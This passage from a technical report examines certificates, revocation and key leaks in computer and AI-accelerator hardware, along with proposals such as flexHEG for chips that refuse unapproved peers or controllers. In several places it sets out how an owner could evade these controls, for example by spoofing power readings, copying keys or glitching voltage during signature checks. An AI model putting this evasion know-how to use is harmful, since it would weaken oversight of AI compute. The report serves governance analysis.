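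The draft also covers a thief who reads a device's secret before delivery. In Caliptra, a root-of-trust design that the draft uses as an example, the owner can program a second random value into fuses when the device arrives. The device derives one of its keys from both values, and the owner can certify that key. The thief can't reproduce it from the original secret alone.

A device can have several issuers at once, such as a data-centre operator and a tenant who rents the machine. The draft still has some empty sections and does not cover revocation.

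Owner-issued certificates help owners identify their hardware. They prove little to anyone who distrusts the owner, because the owner could sign a certificate for a software imitation. Anyone with that concern would have to rely on the vendor or issue certificates too.

### Revoking a certificate and replacing a root

HDCP's licensor distributes revocation lists with films, whereas a verifier checking an H100 queries NVIDIA's online service for the certificates' status at the time of the check. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the possible answers as good, revoked and unknown, and describes a nonce for the certificates that accompany the driver's approved measurements. Querying online removes most of the delay in distributing a list, but it requires a connection, which two components checking each other inside an isolated server would not have.

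Revocation changes the verifier's result. A customer may then refuse to send data to the GPU, but nothing in these documents suggests that the GPU itself stops computing. An owner who uses only his own software and never runs a verifier would not notice the revocation.

Under DICE, a certificate for a key derived from old firmware stops working after an update. If an attacker reinstalls the old firmware, the device derives the old key again and the certificate works again. The Open Compute Project warns that an issuer who wants to withdraw a certificate permanently needs a separate mechanism, such as a revocation list.

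Replacing a root key is harder, and NVIDIA's attestation documents do not give a procedure. A software update can change the root certificate in a verifier. On BlueField-3, NVIDIA could replace the top three certificates through a firmware update. The fourth could stay if the key that signed it is safe, because NVIDIA could certify that key under the new root. If that key were stolen too, NVIDIA would have to replace the fourth certificate in the write-protected memory of every unit. SPDM has had a command for installing certificates since version 1.2, but NVIDIA's published list does not include it.

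An accelerator that checked its controller would itself be a verifier, so it would need its own copy of the root. If the manufacturer stored that copy permanently in the chip, nobody could replace it after a theft.

### The same thefts under HDCP 1 and under certificates

Certificates limit the damage from stolen device keys far better than HDCP 1 did. The right-hand column of this table assumes that each device's private key is random and independent of the others.

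| | HDCP 1 | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| One stolen device key reveals | That device's secret, and so the total it shares with any peer | That device's private key |
| Forty suitable device keys reveal | A working key for every possible device | Forty private keys, and nothing about any other |
| Theft of the top key permits | Computing every device's secret, forging new devices and decrypting recorded video | Certifying false devices, but not computing the private keys of genuine ones |
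| What can be revoked | Single KSVs, which an attacker with the master key can replace at will; not the master key | Single devices or a signing authority; the root only by replacing it in every verifier |

A stolen root key would still compromise the whole class of devices. The thief could certify a fake device under a genuine device's serial number and fool any verifier that checked only the name. The thief could also intercept the connection between a customer and a real GPU and read the data as it passed. The root key could not decrypt sessions recorded earlier, because the two ends create new keys for each session.

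Outsiders cannot easily check that device keys are independent. NVIDIA states that the private keys in its switch tray are held only by the components that sign with them. If a manufacturer derived device keys from a common factory secret, or kept copies of them in a database, one theft could expose every device, as it did with HDCP 1.

### How long the algorithms will last

All the components in NVIDIA's switch tray sign with ECDSA P-384, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, and the published feature list for SPDM gives the same curve. The private key is a large number, and the public key is a point on the curve that the device computes from it. The scheme is secure only as long as nobody has a practical way to compute the private key from the public one, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could do.

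A method like that would be worse than the flaw in HDCP 1. The attacker would need no devices, instead of forty, because every certificate, including the root's, contains a public key. From these, the attacker could compute the private keys of the root and of genuine devices, and the advantages in the right-hand column of the table would disappear.

Vendors can prepare by moving to post-quantum signatures, which rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. SPDM 1.4, which DMTF published in May 2025, supports two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Because ML-DSA is based on lattices and SLH-DSA on hash functions, a weakness in one need not affect the other. The new version also adds ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on session keys. This already matters because an attacker could record encrypted data now and decrypt it once the older methods can be broken. NVIDIA's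 switch-tray documentation, last updated in March 2026, still specifies SPDM 1.1 and P-384.

During the changeover, a device can keep certificates for old and new algorithms side by side. SPDM 1.4 arranges them in banks, one for each signature algorithm, with up to eight certificate chains per bank. But a requester and a responder have to choose one signature algorithm and cannot agree to use an old and a new one together. As long as a verifier accepts the old algorithm, an attacker who can break it will claim to support nothing else. The verifier can refuse the old algorithm, but then it also rejects genuine hardware that supports no other. Film suppliers face the same choice when they decide whether to let HDCP 2 players send a film to HDCP 1 televisions.

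Vendors also need to issue new certificates to installed accelerators while the old signature algorithm is still secure. Before giving an accelerator a new identity, the vendor has to be sure that the request comes from a real one, and the obvious evidence is a signature made with the old key. Once attackers can forge that signature, the vendor can't tell real devices from fake ones remotely. Some chips may never be able to switch completely, because no update can change the permanent code that checks a chip's first firmware, and that code may accept only an older type of signature.

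This became more urgent in December 2026. On the 2nd, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography and to build systems whose algorithms they can easily replace (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods.

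The statement does not name an algorithm, so it does not show whether the signatures in AI hardware are affected. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards include all three algorithms that SPDM 1.4 added. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Owners of installed accelerators cannot set their own date for moving device certificates, because the vendor must supply the new firmware and sign the new identities.

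## Signing-key and device-key failures in certificate-based computer hardware

Certificates remove the flaw that broke HDCP 1, which let attackers calculate the master key from keys taken out of products. The failures described below had other causes. Thieves copied signing keys from company files, manufacturers shipped products with keys meant only for testing, and processors accepted signatures they should have rejected. Several of these failures affected whole product lines, and one cannot be repaired by ordinary means.

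Such cases can't show how often certificate systems fail, because a lost signing key may be in the news within days, while companies have nothing to announce when their keys stay safe. Much of the evidence also comes from Binarly, a firmware-security company that sells tools for finding these problems. But the public record can also miss failures, because a thief who uses a stolen key quietly may never be noticed.

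Manufacturers designed most of this hardware to keep malicious software out, so its owner can run altered firmware on it more easily than an intruder can.

### MSI's stolen signing keys

Intel Boot Guard is meant to prevent a computer from starting with firmware that its manufacturer didn't sign. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) explains the chain of checks. The manufacturer burns the hash of its public key into fuses in the chipset. It uses the matching private key to sign a file containing the hash of a second public key. It then uses the second private key to sign another file, containing the hash of the first firmware to run.

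In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, and released 1.5 terabytes of its data. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) report in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that the data included four private keys for Boot Guard, which affected 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products. In July 2023 Binarly gave the number of devices affected by the Boot Guard keys as 166, but Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* also gives 116, so 166 may be a typing error.

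The four keys cover 116 devices, an average of 29 per key. Anyone with one of these keys can sign altered firmware that every device in its group will accept. The break affects a whole class of devices, but a much smaller class than in HDCP 1, where one table covered every manufacturer. Intel told BleepingComputer that system manufacturers generate these keys and that they are not Intel's own signing keys. A thief with MSI's keys should therefore be unable to sign firmware for another company's computers.

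However, devices from different manufacturers sometimes shared keys. The MSI archive also contained an Intel platform key that affected 14 devices from different manufacturers. A 2022 leak of Lenovo firmware code had exposed five Boot Guard keys and a key for another component, which together affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Binarly found Intel and Supermicro devices that used the same leaked key, and suspected that Intel might be generating keys for some manufacturers. That would not contradict Intel's statement if MSI generated its own keys, but the shared key shows that a buyer cannot tell from a computer's brand whose key protects it.

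The stolen keys are hard to replace because a motherboard made before the theft has the hash of the old public key in its fuses. The board will keep accepting firmware signed with the stolen key, and MSI can't move it to a new top key with an ordinary update because it would reject the new key. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025, and gave the fuses as the reason. Binarly had warned in 2023 that revoking such keys could take years or be impossible by design.

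MSI told customers to download firmware only from its official website, which is sensible advice for someone worried about malware. Binarly compared the firmware images on that site and found no sign that the intruders had inserted malicious code. Neither the advice nor Binarly's finding would hinder an owner who wanted to install altered firmware.

Secret keys can also leak without theft, when a manufacturer publishes them by mistake. In early 2025 someone alerted Binarly to a firmware update package for computers made by Clevo, another Taiwanese company. Matrosov and Pagani found two Boot Guard private keys in the package, and then found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that relied on those keys. The first keys used to break HDCP 1 had also come from published updates, but the Clevo package exposed only the products that used its two keys.

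### PKfail: test keys in finished products

Secure Boot is a separate, later check in which a computer's firmware verifies the software that loads the operating system. Its top-level key is the Platform Key. Anyone who holds the private half of that key can change who controls the platform or add other trusted keys, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024). Each manufacturer is supposed to create its own Platform Key in secure hardware.

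Many manufacturers used a sample key instead. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to computer makers, had given its customers test keys, and some of these ended up in finished products. One certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". The label had no effect on the firmware, which checked keys only against a list in the same computer. The CERT Coordination Center found no automatic safeguard that would have kept a test key out of a product.

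Sharing a test key among competing companies would have been bad practice even if AMI had kept the private half secret. But someone posted the private half of one such key online, protected only by a passcode that others could crack. TechSpot dates the leak to 2022. According to Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024), hardly anyone noticed until Binarly found the file in January 2023. Binarly's researchers did not connect it to commercial products until 2024, when they named the problem PKfail. They counted hundreds of affected devices from several manufacturers and found an untrusted key in about 10% of the firmware in Binarly's collection.

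As with the storage secret in NVIDIA's old graphics cards, no single customer could see that others shared the key.

PKfail was much easier to repair than the MSI theft, because a computer keeps its Platform Key in memory that an update can rewrite. Manufacturers could issue new firmware, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool that replaces the key. Supermicro told the CERT Coordination Center that its latest firmware fixed the problem, while Intel said it no longer supported the affected products. Fujitsu's affected products were data-centre servers. AMI, listed as unaffected, said it had provided the keys for development, not production. The CERT Coordination Center's notice, last revised in January 2025, still listed nine of fifteen vendors as "unknown".

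Matrosov and Pagani measured how publicity affected new firmware. The share with untrusted keys was rising until Binarly announced its findings in July 2024, then fell sharply. As of May 2025, they had found none in firmware released that year. This is encouraging evidence about manufacturers, but it doesn't show how many owners installed the new firmware on computers they already had.

Using more keys would have limited the damage if one leaked. Among the firmware images that Matrosov and Pagani scanned from 2021 to 2024, Acer's contained 6 different Platform Keys and Lenovo's contained 154. A thief who steals one of Lenovo's keys can probably attack fewer models, but Lenovo has many more keys to store and track. Phoenix, one of AMI's competitors, told the CERT centre that every independent firmware supplier has had a customer who failed to replace test keys.

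The same researchers found a certificate marked as a test key in the management controllers of some Supermicro servers, possibly in memory that nobody can rewrite. Supermicro rejected the report, saying that the private key had not leaked and that the company guarded test keys about as well as production keys. Matrosov and Pagani accepted the first point but not the second. The certificate was still in the latest firmware in May 2025. Supermicro may turn out to have been right not to worry if the private key stays secret. A leak could leave the affected servers as hard to repair as MSI's motherboards.

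### AMD's signature check

Researchers at Google could produce signed microcode updates that AMD processors accepted, even though AMD had not lost a signing key. Microcode is the low-level code inside a processor that determines how it carries out instructions. An attacker who controls it can change what the processor does while every program on the machine looks normal.

An AMD processor checks a microcode update in two steps. It first computes a fingerprint of the public key supplied with the update and compares it with a stored value to confirm that the key is AMD's. It then computes a fingerprint of the update and uses the public key to check the signature. For both fingerprints AMD used CMAC, a function designed for two parties who share a secret key. CMAC protects a message from tampering by anyone who lacks the key, but someone who has the key can construct a different message with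 the same fingerprint.

In a simplified example, a number's fingerprint is its remainder after division by a secret number, 97. If AMD's public key is 5,000, its fingerprint is 53. Anyone who learns the secret can add 97 to 5,000 and get 5,097, which has the same fingerprint. If an attacker finds such a number for which they also know the matching private key, the processor will accept their signatures as AMD's.

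Every processor needs the CMAC key to compute the fingerprint. Solar Designer's *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) quotes an explanation from Google's team that an attacker who got the key from one processor could compromise all the others that used it. By comparison, an attacker needed about forty device keys to break HDCP 1. AMD had also chosen the example key from a US government standard for CMAC, so the key was already public. The researchers found it in a first-generation Zen processor, and AMD had kept using it through at least the fourth generation.

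As a demonstration, the team released an update that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4 but mark the result as invalid, so that correctly written programs would ignore it. A malicious update could have defeated SEV-SNP, the AMD feature that protects a cloud customer's virtual machine from the company that runs the server. The attacker needed administrator rights, which the server's owner has.

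Solar Designer also reproduces Google's timeline. Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix 83 days later, on 17 December. The plan was to keep the flaw secret until February, but in January the computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix in its public list of updates. Google announced the flaw on 3 February 2025 and released the details in March. In April, AMD added the fifth Zen generation to the affected products. A June notice on the server maker MiTAC's *Security Center* (2025) repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of anyone using the attack.

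AMD could repair the processors because it could replace the faulty part of the check. The fix uses a secure fingerprint function. A separate security processor installs the fix before the main processor can load any microcode, and a cloud customer can verify from the server's attestation report that it is in place. The CMAC key no longer has to be secret, so AMD doesn't need to revoke anything.

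Getting the fix to every machine took much longer than writing it. The operating system cannot install all of it, so each owner needs new firmware from the computer's manufacturer. *EntrySign* (2026), guidance from the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, still included instructions in April 2026 for checking whether a machine had the fix. A machine without it cannot verify microcode in the new format, and the last version such a machine can use dates from October 2025. An owner who refuses the fix therefore also gives up AMD's later microcode fixes. Losing those may persuade a careful company to update, but it would matter little to someone who wants to keep the flaw.

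### Three attempts to fix Supermicro's controllers

A baseboard management controller should install new firmware only if the server's manufacturer has signed it. In January 2025 Supermicro disclosed a flaw, found by NVIDIA's security researchers, that let an attacker get modified firmware past this check without Supermicro's private key.

*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that Supermicro's repair could be bypassed and that another Supermicro product had a similar flaw. Supermicro repaired both, and Binarly then bypassed the new repairs. Binarly reported one of these later bypasses on 16 October 2025, and Supermicro disclosed it on 17 January 2026 (Binarly, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*). In all, the repairs took more than a year and three rounds of updates.

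Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, examined the final versions for two motherboards and concluded, with two reservations, that they fix the problem. Supermicro was still signing with the same private key, so the old, faulty firmware still has a valid signature, and only an additional check prevents an attacker from reinstalling it. On one board, Supermicro had also put the new check in a less protected part of the controller's software, where an attacker who already had full control of the controller might bypass it.

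The board's hardware root of trust did not stop the modified firmware because it verified only the first part of the controller's software at startup, and Ivanov ran an altered version of a later part. A controller modified this way may still have access to its genuine key, so it could pass a handshake that tests only the key.

Controllers from companies other than Supermicro have flaws too. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei, Supermicro and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Accelerators have also had failures. Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, reported unlocking the full computing power and memory of an NVIDIA cryptocurrency-mining card related to the A100 accelerator, though it is unclear whether a signature check failed.

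### Attestation keys taken from single servers

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access to servers to extract attestation keys. SecurityWeek reported that they also defeated the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs.

Intel and AMD did not dispute the result. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that its products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same view and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, argues that Intel could not fix the underlying weakness with a microcode update.

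That limit is often acceptable to a cloud customer but much less acceptable to a regulator, because the company the regulator distrusts owns the building and employs the guards.

AMD has since responded differently to another physical attack. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, also places the attack outside the company's threat model, but AMD had begun supplying fixes in November 2025. Vendors may therefore fix attacks they consider out of scope, but customers cannot count on it. New physical attacks also keep appearing, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported one in September that affected both companies' products.

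An attacker has to steal attestation keys one device at a time, but may not need many. If the verifier doesn't check which machine is responding, a single genuine key can be used to attest for other machines.

A vendor can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft. Unlike a seller of HDCP decryption boxes, a data-centre owner who extracts a key for his own use sells nothing that an investigator could buy. He can also keep the server running normally, so that its genuine reports hide the false ones. If the vendor did revoke the key and issue a new one to the same server, the owner could extract the new key too.

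### What made repair possible

The cases differ more in how easily manufacturers could repair them than in how many products they affected:

| Case | What failed | Extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI, 2023 | Top signing keys, stolen | Class-wide: 116 devices for Boot Guard | No ordinary update can replace the top Boot Guard key on existing boards |
| PKfail, 2024 | Test keys wrongly shared across products | Class-wide: hundreds of devices | New firmware or a tool that replaces the key |
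| AMD microcode, 2025 | Signature check, which relied on a shared key | Class-wide: five processor generations | New firmware; first fixes after 83 days |
| Supermicro controllers, 2025–26 | Signature check | Class-wide for the affected firmware | New firmware; third attempt succeeded |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Single servers' attestation keys | Per-device, by a repeatable technique | Intel and AMD treat it as out of scope; AMD plans no fix |

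The manufacturer could repair the product if an update could replace the faulty key or check, but someone still had to deliver the update. Secure Boot has a list of forbidden software, much like HDCP's revocation list, and computer makers could get it from either Microsoft or the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard. Matrosov and Pagani found that the Forum's copy lacked some entries in Microsoft's. Manufacturers who used the Forum's copy left their customers open to a publicly known attack for more than six months, although the revocation had been ready.

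Expiry dates can substitute for revocation only if devices enforce them. The same researchers scanned 21,610 firmware images that used one of Intel's integrity checks and found an expired certificate in more than 67% of them. They did not consider this a security problem in itself, but it suggests that manufacturers pay little attention to certificates once a product works.

Manufacturers burn the top key's hash into fuses because an attacker who could replace that key with his own would not need to steal the original. Making every key replaceable would remove this protection. Secure Boot lets the platform's owner change the Platform Key, which helped with PKfail but would be a serious weakness in hardware meant to restrain the owner.

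As a compromise, a manufacturer could burn the hashes of several public keys into each chip and store the spare private keys offline. If a thief stole the key in use, an update could permanently disable it and switch to a spare. Owners with no use for the stolen key would install the update, but an owner using it to run altered firmware would not, unless the chip stopped working without the update or other machines rejected connections from chips that lacked it.

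## Proposals for accelerators that refuse unapproved peers or controllers

Several researchers have proposed accelerators that would reject connections from chips outside an approved group, usually to limit the size of the computer that one owner can assemble. Developers train the most capable AI models on large numbers of accelerators, sometimes more than 100,000, that exchange data at very high speed. A chip that refuses fast links to unapproved chips is of little use for that kind of training.

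### Fixed sets

The simplest design is the fixed set, from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a RAND report by Kulp and colleagues. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorises each to connect only to the others in it. Chips exchange data at full speed within the pod, but their links outside it are slow enough to make it hard to combine many pods into one large training computer.

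A hypothetical example shows how much slow links can delay training. Suppose two pods are training one model and must exchange 2 terabytes of gradients after every step. At 900 gigabytes a second, the speed of an H100's direct links to other accelerators, the exchange takes about two seconds. At 1 gigabyte a second, it takes 33 minutes. But if the owner finds a training method that needs the exchange only once every 500 steps, the slow link adds an average of four seconds per step. O'Gara and colleagues warn that progress in this kind of decentralised training could undermine the fixed set, and they leave open how large a pod should be and how slow its outside links should be.

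The pod would rely on a hardware root of trust, a protected component used to verify the rest. Chips would check for altered firmware or additional chips and stop working if they detected either. An attacker would therefore try to compromise the root of trust and enlarge the pod.

Repairs also pose a problem, because accelerators in large clusters fail often enough that owners need to replace them, and a replacement is not in the original set. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question. If the manufacturer can authorise a new chip after the sale, an attacker can try to imitate the manufacturer. An owner could also report working chips as broken to get more, so the update that admits a new chip to the pod would also have to remove the old one.

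*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a chapter of a policy playbook, suggests selling chips in fixed sets to enforce export restrictions. It also warns that some hardware mechanisms may need years of research before manufacturers can build them securely, and recommends that the US export-control agency consider phasing in its requirements.

### Adjustable caps

O'Gara and colleagues' looser alternative is the adjustable cap described earlier. Accelerators check each other's identities, and a regulator or other trusted body limits how many may connect. Any genuine chip may join, up to the limit. The chips check the limit periodically and cut connections if the regulator has lowered it.

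This makes repairs easy, since any genuine chip can replace a broken one. However, the regulator needs a way to send instructions to chips after they are sold, and an attacker might use it to send a false instruction that raises the cap.

Capping each chip's direct connections also doesn't limit the size of the cluster. If every chip may connect to only two others, an owner can still arrange 10,000 chips in a ring. Training software already uses rings to add up gradients, with each chip passing a partial sum to the next. The cap therefore has to apply to the whole cluster or to the total bandwidth within it, and someone has to count the chips or measure the bandwidth.

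O'Gara and colleagues consider two places to count the chips working together. Data-centre management software has detailed information about how a cluster is connected, but the owner runs that software, and it is unclear whether a regulator could rely on it without making evasion easy. Chips and network equipment are harder to tamper with but have much less information. A network card or switch, for example, has information only about the devices directly connected to it. As a possible solution, the researchers suggest that accelerators encrypt everything they send to each other, so that whoever hands out the decryption keys can decide how many chips may work together.

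### Encrypted cluster formation

*Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) sets out a procedure for accelerators to refuse unapproved peers or controllers. A flexHEG device adds to an ordinary accelerator a guarantee processor, which checks that the accelerator's work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the accelerator and the guarantee processor from tampering. In the version that Petrie and Aarne find most promising for strict rules, all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor can read or control.

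The devices form a cluster in seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which, using a unique identifier for each.
2. Each guarantee processor picks out the devices to which it will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an external governance system or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
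6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. The recipients load the approved session keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

The third step determines who controls the cluster. An external governance system can withhold the keys or attach a time or bandwidth limit to them. It also receives the cluster's layout before any work starts. Petrie and Aarne think this could help international coordination, though a company might not want outsiders to know how it arranges its machines.

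With a local table, the devices need no outside permission. The accelerator's manufacturer would typically supply the table, so everyone, including the owner, would have to trust the manufacturer to list only genuine devices. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors manufacturing publish its own table, so that third parties can compare them. If a manufacturer secretly added a software imitation to its table, the other tables would lack it. But every table needs an update when new accelerators arrive, and a device that accepts updates needs some way to verify who sent them, which usually requires protecting another signing key.

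Each sender uses a single session key for all its recipients. In a cluster of 1,000 devices that all send to each other, this takes 1,000 session keys instead of 999,000, and each sender encrypts its data only once. But anyone who compromises one device gets the session key of every sender that communicates with it, which in this cluster means all of them. The attacker can then read the senders' data or forge it. Petrie and Aarne propose that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a summary of what they have sent. This would expose forgeries but would not stop the attacker from reading the data.

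Some network switches save time by adding up gradients as they pass through. These switches cannot add up encrypted gradients, so they would have to become flexHEG devices too.

Encryption at these speeds is affordable. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so encrypting everything on its direct links to other accelerators would take

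900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

of its computing power. For the slower connection to the rest of the server, the figure is about 0.5%. The H100 already has dedicated circuits that encrypt the slower connection, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that vendors would need similar circuits for the direct links to offer confidential computing across several GPUs. Customers' demand for privacy might therefore pay for much of the hardware that a cap requires.

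### Why retrofits use network cards and management controllers

Petrie and Aarne think that building the guarantee processor into the accelerator's chip or circuit board would give the best security, because attackers find it hard to alter signals that never leave a chip. But this requires the manufacturer's help, and they estimate that changing all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to make the old one useless for frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts serious work, or longer if the growth in computing power slows.

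A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

For this reason they also consider parts that someone could add to existing accelerators. The accelerator's manufacturer would not have to supply these parts, which could matter for countries that cannot buy NVIDIA's newest chips. The two main candidates are parts that data centres already replace.

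One is the network card, which connects an accelerator's server to the rest of the cluster. Data passing between servers has to go through these cards, and modern ones contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon already uses its own cards in NVIDIA's rack-sized NVL72 systems. A flexHEG card could encrypt outgoing data and refuse to send it to unapproved recipients. But NVLink, which directly connects the accelerators in such a rack, bypasses the card, so the card could limit connections between racks better than those within them. Large cloud companies also have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be costly to replace.

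The other is the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), a standard plug-in card that manages a server and handles some of its security. An owner can replace it without replacing the motherboard. The module already has access to information such as power use. It affects the accelerators' performance less than the network card does, so engineers could modify it with less disruption. The NVL72's version is slightly smaller than the standard but has the same electrical connections.

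Petrie and Aarne concede that a retrofitted part may be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator than a built-in one, and they suggest enclosing the part and the accelerator in a tamper-resistant case. They also concede that a control module is easier to deceive because it is not on the main data path. If the module estimates an accelerator's workload from its power use, for example, the owner might feed it false measurements while the accelerator keeps exchanging data over its usual links.

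A retrofitted module can report what it observes and may be able to cut the server's power, but it cannot make an existing accelerator refuse to run without it. The accelerator's own firmware has to enforce that refusal, and only NVIDIA can sign firmware for an H100. A third party could therefore build the approved controller, but the accelerator's vendor would have to make the accelerator require it.

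Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware that requires existing accelerators to obtain occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. The owner would have to install it, and it would offer less protection than new hardware would against someone with physical access. One common attack briefly disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks a signature, which can make the chip accept firmware the vendor never signed.

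### A constructed example: an accelerator that checks its controller

The following design is an invented illustration. An accelerator starts in a restricted mode, at a tenth of its normal speed. Its fuses contain the hash of the vendor root key, and it has a counter of its own operating hours that nobody can turn back. The server's management controller has a private key and a certificate. The accelerator then proceeds as follows:

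1. **Challenge.** It sends the controller a new random number.
2. **Certificate.** It receives the controller's certificate and traces the signatures back to the vendor root.
3. **Freshness.** It receives a signed reply containing the random number and a fingerprint of the controller's firmware. It checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved firmware.
4. **Revocation.** It checks for a signed statement from the vendor's online service that this controller's certificate is still good. The statement is valid for 720 operating hours, or 30 days of continuous use.
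5. **Full function.** It switches to full speed and repeats the check every hour, so that the owner cannot remove the controller after startup.

| Step | Trusted party | If the owner replaces the controller | If the vendor's service is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The accelerator's designer, for unpredictable random numbers | The accelerator challenges the new controller | No effect |
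| Certificate | The vendor and any factory that signs on its behalf | The vendor's own spare passes; another company's fails unless the vendor has certified it | No effect, because the accelerator can verify the root itself |
| Freshness | The controller's manufacturer, for keeping the private key inside the controller; whoever approves its firmware | A spare with newer firmware fails until the accelerator has the new list | The accelerator cannot download a new list |
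| Revocation | The vendor's service, and any government that can give it orders | The accelerator needs a statement about the new controller | An existing statement lasts up to 30 days; a spare cannot get one |
| Full function | The accelerator's vendor, whose firmware acts on the result | Restricted mode until the spare has passed | Full speed until the statement expires, then restricted mode |

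A replacement accelerator can already verify the root, but it still needs its own statement from the service. During an outage, it therefore also has to start in restricted mode.

The statement replaces an ordinary revocation list because the accelerator has no trusted clock, so an owner could keep giving it an old list from before the vendor revoked his controller. To prevent this, the accelerator sends the service a new random number, which the service includes in the statement. The owner can relay these messages but cannot reuse an old statement, because it would contain the wrong number.

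The vendor has to decide what happens when a statement expires. If the accelerator keeps running at full speed, a hostile owner can defeat revocation by disconnecting the cable. If it slows down, an outage at the vendor can disrupt service for every customer.

Early renewal reduces the harm from an outage. If accelerators renewed their 30-day statements only on the last day, a one-day outage would slow about one in thirty of them. If they renew every 15 days, each always has at least 15 days left, so a shorter outage affects no running accelerator. But an owner with a stolen controller key could renew his statement just before the vendor revoked the key and then use the accelerator for another 30 days. A longer validity period would protect honest customers from longer outages, but it would also give someone with a stolen key proportionally more time.

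Repairs during an outage would be a smaller problem. Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, and 2% of the 12,500 controllers fail each year. About ten would fail during a 15-day outage, leaving 80 accelerators in restricted mode until the service returned.

The online service would also help the vendor detect copied keys. An owner who extracted one controller's private key could load it into thousands of unapproved controllers, all of which would pass the first three steps. But each accelerator would request a statement about the same controller. If the vendor received requests from 5,000 accelerators about a controller built for a server with eight, it would know something was wrong. Counting requests would not expose an owner who disabled the check inside the accelerators, because they would no longer need statements.

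After a successful check, the approved controller would still have to enforce a rule, such as a limit on cluster size, from outside the main data path.

### Objections from vendors and owners

An owner who has paid for an accelerator may reasonably object to anyone else having the power to slow it down or turn it off. How far this objection applies depends on the design. A fixed set needs no further instructions once it leaves the factory, but the adjustable cap is meant to let a trusted body reduce what chips can do after they are sold, and anyone who stole that body's key could do the same.

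Petrie and Aarne propose that a flexHEG device accept new rules only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, approve them. Different kinds of update could require different approvals. This would stop a single vendor or government from changing the rules alone, though a large enough group could still agree to disable someone's chips. It could also delay an urgent security fix if one of the parties withheld its approval.

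Owners have practical reasons to worry about outages and false alarms. Some flexHEG designs would permanently disable an accelerator when their sensors detected tampering, for example by discharging large capacitors into it, so a faulty sensor could destroy an expensive chip. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare and the system to add little to the total cost of a data centre. Their rough guess is that the added cost would become a significant burden at 1–2% in typical conditions and at 5% if regulation required the system. They think an enclosure that only leaves evidence of tampering is enough to verify how an owner has used the chips. CNAS (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, likewise recommends tamper-evident chips as a feasible next step where occasional inspections are possible. This approach would avoid automatic destruction but require owners to let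 inspectors into the data centre.

Foreign buyers have more to fear from depending on a vendor's approval, since the vendor's government might order it to withhold that approval. The flexHEG proposal tries to address this. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presented the idea as a means of international governance, and the 2025 study calls for open-source designs that outsiders can compare with scans of randomly chosen chips. A device might also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. Petrie and Aarne note that adding processors may make it easier to sabotage the accelerator through a single compromised one.

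These measures could persuade a foreign buyer that the guarantee processor is trustworthy. They show much less about the accelerator beside it, whose design remains secret. The interlock helps people verify the accelerator's communications without trusting its internal workings, but it does not address a buyer's suspicion that the vendor has hidden an off switch in the accelerator itself.

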